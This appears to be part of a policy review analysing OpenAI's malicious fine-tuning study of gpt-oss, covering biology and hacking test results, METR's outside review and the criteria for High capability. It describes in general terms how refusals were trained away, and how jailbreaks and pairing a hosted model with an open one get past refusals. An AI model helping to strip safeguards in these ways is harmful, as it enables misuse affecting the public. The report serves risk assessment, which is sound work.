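The delay between closed and open models affects how much warning people get. Mozilla put it at about 4.4 months in September 2026, while CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. On Arena, the best open model was 33 points behind the best closed one in June 2026, which means people would have preferred the open model's answers about 45% of the time. These figures measure different things, and none is specific to dangerous abilities. CAISI found the widest gap on its private tests, which included hacking, so the delay in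 hacking ability may be longer.

In the example, if a new open model comes out every three months, the fifth arrives after 15 months. If closed models improve at the same rate and are 4.4 months ahead, they reach 80 after about 10.6 months, or after seven months if they are eight months ahead. NTIA recommended using the abilities of leading closed models as this kind of early warning because open models were likely to match them within months or years. Four months is long enough to run tests and fix some software vulnerabilities, but probably too short to prepare for a new pathogen.

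The same delay can make a comparison with closed models misleading. The provider of a hosted model can block requests and close accounts, while anyone can retrain an open model. Yet once a hosted model scores 80, a developer can argue that an open model with the same score adds nothing to what is available, even if it is the first uncontrolled model above the danger line.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models and warned that a series of small steps could add up. Unlike Google and Meta, OpenAI first made its own model as dangerous as it could through training.

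## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model. It trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They published the study on 5 August 2025, the date on the gpt-oss model card. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

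### The case against refusal scores

Wallace and colleagues cite the first Gemma and Llama 3 papers as examples of developers estimating harm from how often a model refused unsafe prompts. They consider these scores useful but see one key flaw in them, because the scores measure only the released version and a determined attacker can train a different one.

OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, which would be a perfect result on a refusal test. After the fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute such gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability in biology.

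OpenAI easily removed the model's refusals with an extra stage of training that rewarded compliance. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell close to 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect data on the harmful subject and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The release matters most to attackers with this limit, because someone who could build such a model would gain little from the published weights. Less skilled attackers would have to rely on a copy that someone else had altered.

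The seven-figure budget could cover the computing needed to build such a model. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4.2 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. The attacker would still need expertise, training data, and money for failed experiments. Whether an attacker could replace gpt-oss instead of modifying it therefore depends more on skill than on the price of chips.

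OpenAI gave its hypothetical attacker a large advantage by training with the same reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models. Few outsiders had anything comparable in 2025, so the study probably overestimates what most attackers could have done that year with the same data.

### How OpenAI retrained the model

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially improved biology scores in its earlier work. It also trained the model on biology questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI added exercises in that skill. A novice would not have had the expertise to assemble some of this material.

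OpenAI trained the cybersecurity copy on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, with access to a command line and a web browser. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. It also blocked websites with published solutions so that the model couldn't look up the answers instead of solving the challenges itself.

OpenAI ran every version at the highest reasoning setting. It didn't release the altered weights, and it described the training only in general terms to avoid giving attackers instructions.

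### Results in biology

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help they couldn't otherwise get towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI used four internal tests, most of them harmless proxies. It compared the fine-tuned model with experts, other open models and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI offered only as a hosted service and had rated below High.

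| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on biological threats) | 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking |
| Tacit Knowledge (know-how that is hard to look up) | 80% | Below | One point above | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
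| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

The baselines differ in kind. For Tacit Knowledge, a multiple-choice test, the 80% is a consensus score based on the most common expert answer to each question, which cancels out many individual mistakes. OpenAI adds in the model card that an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and that every model in the comparison beat that. Whether the models do better or worse than experts on this test therefore depends on which baseline is used.

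On ProtocolQA, the models scored below both the median expert's 42% and the 54% baseline, which OpenAI calls a consensus score in the model card and an 80th-percentile score in the paper. The fine-tuned model fell short of the experts even though OpenAI had trained it specifically to find errors in protocols.

For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, scientists with doctorates wrote down protocols they had used in the laboratory that weren't available online, then introduced realistic mistakes, such as a badly prepared tissue sample. OpenAI used 52 questions, one per protocol, and used the 80th percentile score of 12 experts as its baseline. This is probably the best of the four tests of practical knowledge, because a model can't do well by remembering a published answer.

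On Tacit Knowledge, Wallace and colleagues report in their paper that the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point, but in the model card o3 has the highest score. The researchers used a near-final version of gpt-oss for the paper and the released version for the model card, and they warn that the numbers are not exactly comparable. Because the one-point lead disappears between two such similar versions, the result is best read as a tie.

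On Tacit Knowledge, OpenAI also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer. This didn't raise the score, which is some evidence that just using more computing power when running the model would not have helped an attacker with questions of this kind.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests, covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and expertise that only a few biologists have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

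These differences are small for tests of this size. The virology test had 101 questions and the one on rare expertise had 70. A score near 50% on 101 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points, just from which questions happen to be on the test. Averaging over four tests narrows the margin to perhaps 4 or 5 points, which is about the size of the lead over DeepSeek.

SecureBio also did work that can't be summarized as a benchmark score, including longer design tasks and manual red teaming. OpenAI reports that across SecureBio's whole assessment, the fine-tuned model generally did better than R1-0528 but remained below OpenAI's o3 models in "overall reliability and depth". That gap would be more noticeable to someone who needs help through a long project than to someone comparing average test scores.

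SecureBio finished its comparison before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI tested those models itself in a follow-up and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The claim that gpt-oss barely advanced the frontier of open models depends heavily on these follow-up tests, because SecureBio had compared gpt-oss with only one other open model, R1-0528, and gpt-oss had beaten it.

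### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning made much less difference to hacking. On the professional challenges, the retrained copy did slightly better than the original, but the gain was within the margin of error. In the model card, the retrained copy scored 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI gave each model 12 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

OpenAI also used five network exercises, in which a model must plan and carry out an entire attack on a simulated company network. Every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each exercise. A model with a 10% chance of success per trial would fail all 30 only about 4% of the time, so the true success rate on any one exercise was probably below 10%. The paper implies that models had some success with hints, but the model card reports none.

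Wallace and colleagues explain why the training achieved so little in hacking. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, but the original gpt-oss never refused anything in the hacking tests. The browser didn't help much either, because the retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found useful information by browsing in only 4%. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or giving up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks, which left less for specialised training to fix.

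OpenAI also tried other methods, including training on successful solutions from a stronger internal model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four points, and none would have brought the model up to o3's level.

A patient attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how far that would get, the researchers fitted the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

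where k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α allows for a model making the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose p is 10%. If every attempt is independent, α is 1 and 12 attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5, the same 12 attempts give only 31%. For the professional challenges, the fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%.

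The target determines whether needing 367 attempts is a real obstacle. For example, someone searching for weaknesses in open-source software that a hospital runs can make every attempt on a private machine, but someone attacking the hospital's live network would risk being noticed long before the last one.

### The argument in steps

OpenAI's argument about absolute risk has five steps:

1. OpenAI's training produced a version of gpt-oss-120b about as dangerous as a skilled attacker could make.
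2. The tests cover the abilities a model would need for High capability.
3. On these tests, the fine-tuned model does not exceed o3 overall.
4. o3 is below High capability.
5. An attacker therefore can't bring gpt-oss-120b to High capability by fine-tuning it.

There is also a shorter argument about marginal risk, which applies only to biology:

1. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scores at or near gpt-oss.
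2. The release therefore adds little to what attackers can get from open models.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and agreed that the model had not reached High capability in either field. The study's reasoning is much more explicit than anything Google, Meta or DeepSeek had published about modified copies, so readers can check where it might fail. If one of its premises is wrong, gpt-oss may still be safe, but the study no longer shows that it is.

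### How close the training came to the worst case

OpenAI's claim to have found the worst case is the hardest to support, because a failed attempt to make a model more dangerous might only mean that the attempt was poor. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their attempt may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and patchy. For cybersecurity, it included plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real examples of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor). They gave the model basic tools, although other researchers had got better results from systems that split an attack among several cooperating agents.

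They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which is good at improving a model's reasoning but may be slow at teaching it facts. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data. An attacker could collect similar documents and train the model on them at length, which OpenAI didn't do. But the researchers compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model that had seen more biology and found no measurable effect from the filtering, so adding the missing material back may not help an attacker much.

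Some of the results suggest that OpenAI was near the limit of what its methods could achieve. Several techniques gave small gains or none, and the remaining failures on hacking tasks were not specific to hacking. But OpenAI used methods available in mid-2025, and later attackers may have better ones. In the model card, OpenAI describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds, because better tools or training could raise them substantially.

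Before release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and the evaluation group METR to review the method. METR (2025) reviewed only the methodology and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### What the tests measure

Wallace and colleagues argue that the network exercises are a useful proxy because they test skills that an attacker needs. A poor score is therefore strong evidence that a model can't carry out an attack by itself, although a good score would not prove High capability. On that reasoning, 0% in all five exercises is the most convincing result in the study.

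It is less convincing for attacks that people carry out with a model's help. A human expert could do the planning that gpt-oss was bad at and use the model for individual steps, such as looking for a flaw in a program. The network exercises don't measure how much that would speed up the expert.

The biology results have a similar problem. OpenAI defines High capability by how much a model helps novices, but compares the models with experts. Falling short of experts is weak evidence that a model gives novices little uplift. Suppose a novice would find the error in 5% of failed protocols, a model finds it in 40% and the median expert in 42%. The model is below the expert baseline but could still help the novice a great deal.

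Written questions also don't test manual skill, so they make the models look more useful to an attacker than they are. A correct answer doesn't help someone who can't carry out the procedure. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is better evidence on this point. Hosted models gave novices no clear advantage in the trial, although nobody in it used a maliciously fine-tuned model.

### The comparison with o3

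The comparison with o3 avoids some of these problems. A test that is too easy or leaves out manual skill affects both models, and OpenAI had already assessed o3. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 with its refusals removed, so refusals couldn't lower o3's scores and make gpt-oss look stronger by comparison. For cybersecurity, it used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

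gpt-oss was also trained on material similar to the tests, which tends to raise test scores more than real ability. A version that only ties with o3 after this training is therefore probably less useful than o3 in practice. SecureBio's finding about reliability and depth fits this explanation.

The margins are small, though. TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions, so a model that scored 30% could easily have a true ability above or below the 36.4% baseline. OpenAI's error bars for the hacking tests are also too narrow. Wallace and colleagues call them 95% intervals, but they cut off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of their simulated results, which gives a 90% interval. They also resampled only the attempts at each challenge, so the error bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of challenges.

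A bigger concern is how far below High o3 is. OpenAI both set the threshold and rated o3 against it, and "below" could mean well below or only just below. On 17 July 2025, 19 days before it published the study, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model that it treated as having High capability in biology, so the biology threshold was somewhere between the two models. The margin was larger in cybersecurity, where OpenAI judged both models to be well below High.

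If OpenAI had underestimated o3's risks, it could have added filters to the service or restricted access, but it can't do that with gpt-oss. The study used o3's risk rating, which was good enough for a reversible decision, to support an irreversible one. A more cautious argument would have required the fine-tuned model to score below o3 by some fixed margin, and the model would probably have failed that requirement on SecureBio's four tests.

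### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm and gave it a browser, then compared it with versions of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking that had neither the fine-tuning nor a browser. On the long-form questions, OpenAI had to use jailbreaks to get any answers from the rival models.

This unfairness strengthens the marginal-risk argument. Suppose fine-tuning raises gpt-oss from 50 to 58 on some test, and a rival without that fine-tuning scores 55, so the measured lead is three points. If the same training would add two points to the rival's score, the true lead is one point, and if it would add eight, the rival is ahead by five. As long as the training doesn't make the rival worse, the true lead can't be larger than the measured one. Wallace and colleagues make the same argument in general terms, noting that most differences in setup favoured gpt-oss and that they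 are underestimating the worst case for the other models.

If Kimi K2 was about as capable as the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any special training, the same fine-tuning might make it more dangerous than any model in the study. OpenAI had no duty to test a competitor's product to that standard, and lacked the capacity to do so for every model. But readers can't tell from the study how dangerous the best open models already were, and OpenAI used that level as the baseline for measuring the risk gpt-oss added.

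OpenAI's summary of the marginal risk is that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new biological capability. The clearest evidence comes from TroubleshootingBench, where both the original and the fine-tuned model beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin. This result is awkward for OpenAI because it built the test to measure practical laboratory knowledge that models can't have memorised. The rivals might have closed some of the gap with the same tools and training.

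Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run and retrain. gpt-oss-120b is easier to run and retrain than the much larger R1, just as Gemma and Muse Glimmer were easier than their larger rivals. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors they did not measure.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI reported no comparison with other open models and used o3 as its only baseline. If its judgement about absolute risk in that field were wrong, OpenAI would have no other argument in the study to rely on.

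### Self-improvement and the smaller model

A third danger in OpenAI's framework is that a model could speed up AI research, including work on its own successors. A model has High capability in this category if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI did not train a copy of gpt-oss to test for this, arguing that the model was far from the threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

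OpenAI did test the model without such training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4%, and OpenAI describes its own hosted models as performing similarly. On a test built from code changes that OpenAI's staff had made, gpt-oss was two points behind o4-mini, a smaller hosted model. Neither result shows a model close to replacing an engineer. In the hacking experiment, extra training did little for the model's general weaknesses on long tasks, which gives the argument some indirect support, but it would still have been better to try the training here too. The threshold also describes help to OpenAI's own researchers, so it isn't clear what reaching it would mean for an outsider with a downloaded copy.

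OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b and applied the result to gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model it released the same day. This is reasonable for judging absolute risk, because the smaller model scored lower on most general tests (74.2% against 80.9% on GPQA with tools, for example) and an attacker could train either model the same way. Meta's inference was weaker when it rated Muse Glimmer from results for Muse Spark, because outsiders could retrain only Glimmer.

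gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, so for someone with a home computer, the relevant alternatives are other small models. OpenAI compared the larger gpt-oss-120b with Kimi K2 and R1-0528, which that person can't run, so the study doesn't measure how much marginal risk gpt-oss-20b added among such users.

### The warning about small steps

Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, in case a series of releases gradually pushes open models to dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements". The earlier example of five releases that each add four points illustrates this problem.

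OpenAI also explains that it gave marginal risk more weight than usual because it can do so little once the weights are out. That reasoning makes sense if a model must both be below High capability and add little to the risk from what is already available. It would not make sense if meeting either condition were enough, because being unable to recall a model is a reason for more caution. OpenAI believed gpt-oss met both conditions, so it never had to decide what to do with a model that met only one.

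Other developers may soon face that decision. The researchers expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach High capability. Malicious fine-tuning tests would then give a developer a reason not to release a model, but they wouldn't make the model safer. The researchers suggested that continued releases would need new methods, such as ways to stop people training a model for certain tasks, along with better public defences against biological and cyber attacks.

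### gpt-oss-safeguard and later releases

OpenAI did not repeat the study for its next open-weight release. On 29 October 2025 it published two content moderation models, made by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b to label text according to a written policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says that OpenAI added no biology or cybersecurity data, and that its earlier worst-case work therefore "cross applies".

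This argument is fairly strong because the study was meant to estimate what anyone could make from gpt-oss by further training, and the safeguard models are themselves products of further training. An attacker has no obvious advantage in starting from one of them instead of the original. General ability also barely changed. On a test of academic knowledge in 14 languages, the larger model's average at the highest reasoning setting fell from 81.3% to 80.9%.

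One weakness is that OpenAI did the extra training, with data that an outsider might not have. The larger model clearly learned something from it, since its accuracy at applying several policies at once rose from 32.5% to 46.3%. Sorting text by policy is very different from troubleshooting a virology experiment, but a short run of the existing biology tests would have confirmed that nothing relevant had changed.

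OpenAI reran its refusal tests on the safeguard models in case people used them as chatbots against its advice. The smaller safeguard model gave unsafe answers to 34.3% of a difficult set of requests about violent crime, compared with 25.6% for gpt-oss-20b. The larger one also got worse in several categories, including requests about self-harm, though it improved in others. So even the models' own developer could weaken their refusals by accident. Malicious fine-tuning wouldn't reveal this damage, because it measures what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals on purpose.

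OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes GPT-5.6 and several GPT-6 models but describes none of them as open-weight.

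## How outside reviewers judged the gpt-oss study

OpenAI chose the attack, carried it out and rated the result in its malicious fine-tuning study, so outsiders' opinions of the method matter a lot. The most detailed published review is by METR, one of the three parties OpenAI consulted before releasing gpt-oss. METR published it in October 2025, at least eight weeks after the weights were released.

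### What METR saw

METR checked OpenAI's method but did not train or test a model itself. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of assessment a "methodology review".

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from a maliciously fine-tuned copy of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models. The reviewers could also question the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b afterwards, taking the reviewers' advice into account. METR judged the follow-up from the published paper and OpenAI's explanations.

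Using o4-mini as a stand-in for gpt-oss was reasonable, because Wallace and colleagues found that the two models scored about the same on general and biology tests. Reviewers can read o4-mini's transcripts to see whether it failed because it refused, mishandled a tool or didn't know the answer, but they can't use them to find mistakes that only gpt-oss makes.

OpenAI also restricted what the reviewers could recommend. Recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could get. The time limit ruled out trials with people, which give the most direct evidence of uplift. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, took 39 sessions over a summer.

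METR covered only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. A reviewer could therefore approve of OpenAI's method and still oppose the release.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. The edit concerned differences between the early draft and the published paper, which METR had mentioned while discussing OpenAI's criteria for High capability. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, so readers know that the versions differed in a way relevant to the criteria, but not what the differences were. The criteria are the only urgent issue METR still considers unresolved.

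### The urgent recommendations

METR sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory protocols. According to METR, o3 was close to OpenAI's High threshold and had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A maliciously fine-tuned model that also beat the experts on ProtocolQA would have been hard to rate below High.

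METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA scores. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also confirmed that the model never refused these questions, and it added TroubleshootingBench, a similar test that models could not have memorised. The new test was probably the most valuable result of the outside review. It also made the study less favourable to OpenAI, because it is the test on which gpt-oss most clearly beat other open models.

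METR also wanted OpenAI to fine-tune the model on material more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI responded by training the model to find mistakes that o3 had inserted into protocols from the internet. This training makes the model's failure to match the experts more convincing. But o3's mistakes may differ from the ones people make in a laboratory, so real examples might have helped the model more.

Outside reviewers also asked for plots of how biology and hacking scores change when the model gets more computing power during a test. METR says OpenAI did this for one test. Wallace and colleagues also plot hacking success against the number of attempts, but for biology they plot only the Tacit Knowledge test.

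METR asked what computing power, expertise and data OpenAI assumed a low-resource attacker would have. OpenAI responded by defining its attacker as having a seven-figure computing budget and left cost estimates for later. METR counts this recommendation as implemented, though few people would call that attacker low-resource. The missing estimates hardly affect the question of absolute risk, because if a rich attacker can't bring the model to High capability, a poor one can't either. They matter more for estimating how many people could make a copy as capable as OpenAI's, since far more people could do it for $5,000 than for $5 million.

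The fifth recommendation was to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, which OpenAI's model card calls "pre- and post-naughtification rates", and to separate refusals from failures of ability. OpenAI added results for a version with only its refusals removed, so readers can see how much difference the biology and hacking training made.

The remaining urgent recommendation was to give clear criteria for High capability, and METR classifies it as only partially addressed.

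| Type of recommendation | High-urgency, implemented | All, implemented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR's table adds up to eight implemented recommendations, but METR reports that OpenAI counted nine. The extra one is probably the recommendation about criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented in the model card.

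In its summary, OpenAI reported that it received 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high-urgency. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's count of 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. That leaves five from the other two reviewers, so even if all five were urgent, the total would be 11, not 12. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations.

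OpenAI implemented three of METR's 11 non-urgent recommendations and ran only two of the six additional tests METR proposed. METR describes only its urgent recommendations in detail, so outsiders can't judge how much the other four tests would have added.

### The unpublished criteria for High capability

METR asked which expert baselines a model must exceed for OpenAI to rate it High, and why. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, and OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry.

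Pre-registering a threshold means setting it before seeing the results, so nobody can change it to get the answer they want. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or the procedure it followed, so outsiders can't check whether the thresholds are sensible or whether OpenAI kept to them.

In the model card, OpenAI calls ProtocolQA a required part of the assessment and gives 36.4% as an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench. It also reports that the fine-tuned gpt-oss does not meet OpenAI's thresholds on complex protocol debugging. This suggests that the debugging tests were decisive, but OpenAI doesn't explain what combination of results would have led to a High rating.

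The missing criteria matter in practice because Tacit Knowledge has two expert baselines and o3 beats only the lower one. METR presumably used the lower baseline when it counted three of four baselines beaten. With the higher baseline, the count would be two.

OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench during the project, so it couldn't have set a threshold for that test before the study began, though it could have done so before running any models on it. METR acknowledges that new tests make pre-registration harder. It writes that a developer would ideally publish its thresholds and not change them for each model. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers could regularly update concrete thresholds, as long as they share them with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. Sharing a threshold would give attackers very little, because it is only a number, with no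 instructions.

OpenAI could publish its thresholds and still keep some discretion by explaining in public why it departed from one. There is a reasonable case for that discretion. OpenAI's framework lets it consider how reliable a test is, and ProtocolQA had just turned out to overestimate performance. A rigid rule could have turned that error into a wrong rating.

### A company that retrains the model

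METR also points out that an actor with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker might make gpt-oss more dangerous, on purpose or by accident. OpenAI had not asked METR to consider this case. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights.

A start-up might spend $30 million training gpt-oss on its own laboratory records to help with drug development, then publish the result for other researchers. Someone who wanted to misuse that model would only have to remove its refusals, which costs little. OpenAI simulated neither the start-up, which has more money than the attacker OpenAI assumed, nor the person misusing the published model, who needs much less skill than that attacker.

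OpenAI also assumed that its attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch. That assumption is less suited to the start-up, which might be able to afford to build its own model but would have no reason to when a good one is free. This case leaves a gap in OpenAI's argument about absolute risk, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss adds much marginal risk, because the start-up could have used another company's open model instead.

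Wallace and colleagues recognise that dangerous abilities could be "a byproduct of fine-tuning for benign capabilities", such as general science. But they tested an attack with a seven-figure budget, and a large company could retrain the model far more extensively. A company that publishes such a derivative would need to make its own case for release, and OpenAI's study would be a poor substitute for new tests.

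### Recommendations OpenAI declined

OpenAI explains in the model card why it did not adopt three of the high-urgency recommendations. These three probably came from SecureBio or the researcher Daniel Kang, because METR considers all six of its own at least partly addressed.

One recommendation was to use best-of-N scaffolding in all the tests, meaning that a model produces several answers or possible next steps and then picks the best. OpenAI replied that it had already done some scaffolding experiments and expected little benefit from repeating every test. Its hacking results support this, but the evidence is thinner for biology, where OpenAI only took the most common answer to multiple-choice questions. That is not the same as having a model judge long answers and choose the best. Wallace and colleagues' list of limitations includes best-of-N with a language model as judge among the methods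 that could raise scores.

Another reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. OpenAI also considered broader changes to its criteria out of scope for the release.

Whether keeping ProtocolQA was the cautious choice depends on how OpenAI uses it. If a model must reach the expert level on every test to be rated High, failing any one test rules out that rating. By METR's count, o3 beat the experts on three tests out of four and still wasn't rated High, so ProtocolQA may have kept it below that level. There is a good argument for requiring the test anyway, because a model that can't find out why an experiment failed is much less useful to a novice. But without the published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether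 keeping ProtocolQA made a High rating more or less likely.

In the last recommendation OpenAI declined, the reviewer asked it to score a combination of models. An attacker could send harmless-looking questions to a strong hosted model and use an open model only for the questions the hosted one refuses. OpenAI replied that its hosted models already answered nearly all the test questions, which are mostly harmless proxies, so scoring the combination would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

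This is a fair objection to running the exercise on those tests, but it also shows a limitation of the tests. The exception was Gryphon Free Response, whose questions are openly about biological threats, so a hosted model would refuse them and an open model could answer instead. OpenAI's comparison with a version of o3 without refusals addresses part of the concern. An attacker who uses ordinary o3, and a weaker open model for the questions o3 refuses, should rarely get better results than o3 would by answering everything.

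That covers absolute risk better than marginal risk. Suppose someone needs answers to ten questions for a project, and a hosted model answers eight well and refuses two. An open model that can answer the other two would let them finish the project, even if it would do worse than the hosted model across all ten. The release would add little if DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 could already answer those two questions. OpenAI could have tested this by giving each open model the questions that o3 refused.

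### Peer review and later commentary

Wallace and colleagues later presented the study at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. Acceptance means the conference considered the study a worthwhile contribution to research, but it doesn't show whether releasing gpt-oss was wise.

Wallace and colleagues changed the conclusion of their abstract for the conference version. In August 2025 they wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the ICLR abstract, they write that the results led them to believe the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". The newer claim is harder to support because the study measured the model's capabilities, not harm. In the August version, they had said that they did not aim to make a final determination of the release's risk level.

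Other researchers have mostly welcomed the idea of testing a model after harmful fine-tuning, but they doubt that anyone yet knows how to find the worst case. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing the worst-case risk of open weights requires analyzing malicious fine-tuning, but that it is unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

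The worst case is hard to find partly because, as Casper and colleagues explain, the result of a fine-tuning attack depends on the data, learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm, and testing every combination is impractical. Researchers don't yet know which combinations they need to test. A safeguard that survives one kind of alteration may fail against another. Testing more attacks would make OpenAI's claim to have found the worst case more convincing.

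*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on classifying possible attackers, gives a less reassuring reading of OpenAI's results. It notes that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on Tacit Knowledge, and cites this as evidence that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. OpenAI had used its comparison with o3 to argue that gpt-oss was safe enough to release. Both readings can be right, because a model can be below a danger threshold and also very close in capability to a hosted model that its developer can still restrict.

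No one appears to have published an experiment that got more biology or hacking capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, which would be the most direct challenge to OpenAI's estimate. The lack of such a result only weakly supports the estimate, since few outsiders have comparable training software, and anyone who succeeded in biology would have good reason not to publish the details. A biology result would also be hard to prove, because outsiders can't run the same comparison without the fine-tuned weights and the Tacit Knowledge questions, neither of which OpenAI has released. A hacking result would be easier to check because OpenAI drew its challenges from public competitions.

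### Whether other developers adopted the method

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Google's report on Gemma 4 and Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer, both from 2026, describe no such test. Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro did not include one either.

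Cost is probably part of the reason. A developer needs suitable data, people who can train a model well and specialists in the dangerous subject. Developers also have no standard procedure. Casper and colleagues describe two recent toolkits for testing altered models, but neither covers the full range of alterations. They warn that without common tests, developers may miss dangerous abilities or adopt superficial safeguards that do well only on the tests they choose.

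A developer also takes a commercial risk by running the test. If the retrained copy proves dangerous, the developer has to either withhold a finished product or publish it despite knowing the result. A developer that skips the test avoids this choice, and no common standard penalises skipping it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes to change this by making capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. It would also have developers consider a range of possible derivatives, including merged, compressed and distilled models. That is considerably more than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Developers that add safeguards to the weights, as Meta did with its extra safety training for Muse Spark Open, would need similar tests to learn how much retraining those safeguards can withstand.

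## Safeguards built into the weights, and whether they survive modification

Anyone who copies a model also gets the safeguards built into its weights. Refusal training is the most common example. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or add training meant to make later harmful fine-tuning less effective. Unlike a filter or an account ban, these safeguards work without a server that the developer controls. But a downloader can retrain the weights, and some of these safeguards survive retraining much better than others.

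Meta's Muse Spark family is a useful test case because Meta kept the first version closed in April 2026, behind several layers of protection, and published the weights of a later version that October.

### Muse Spark's rating before and after safeguards

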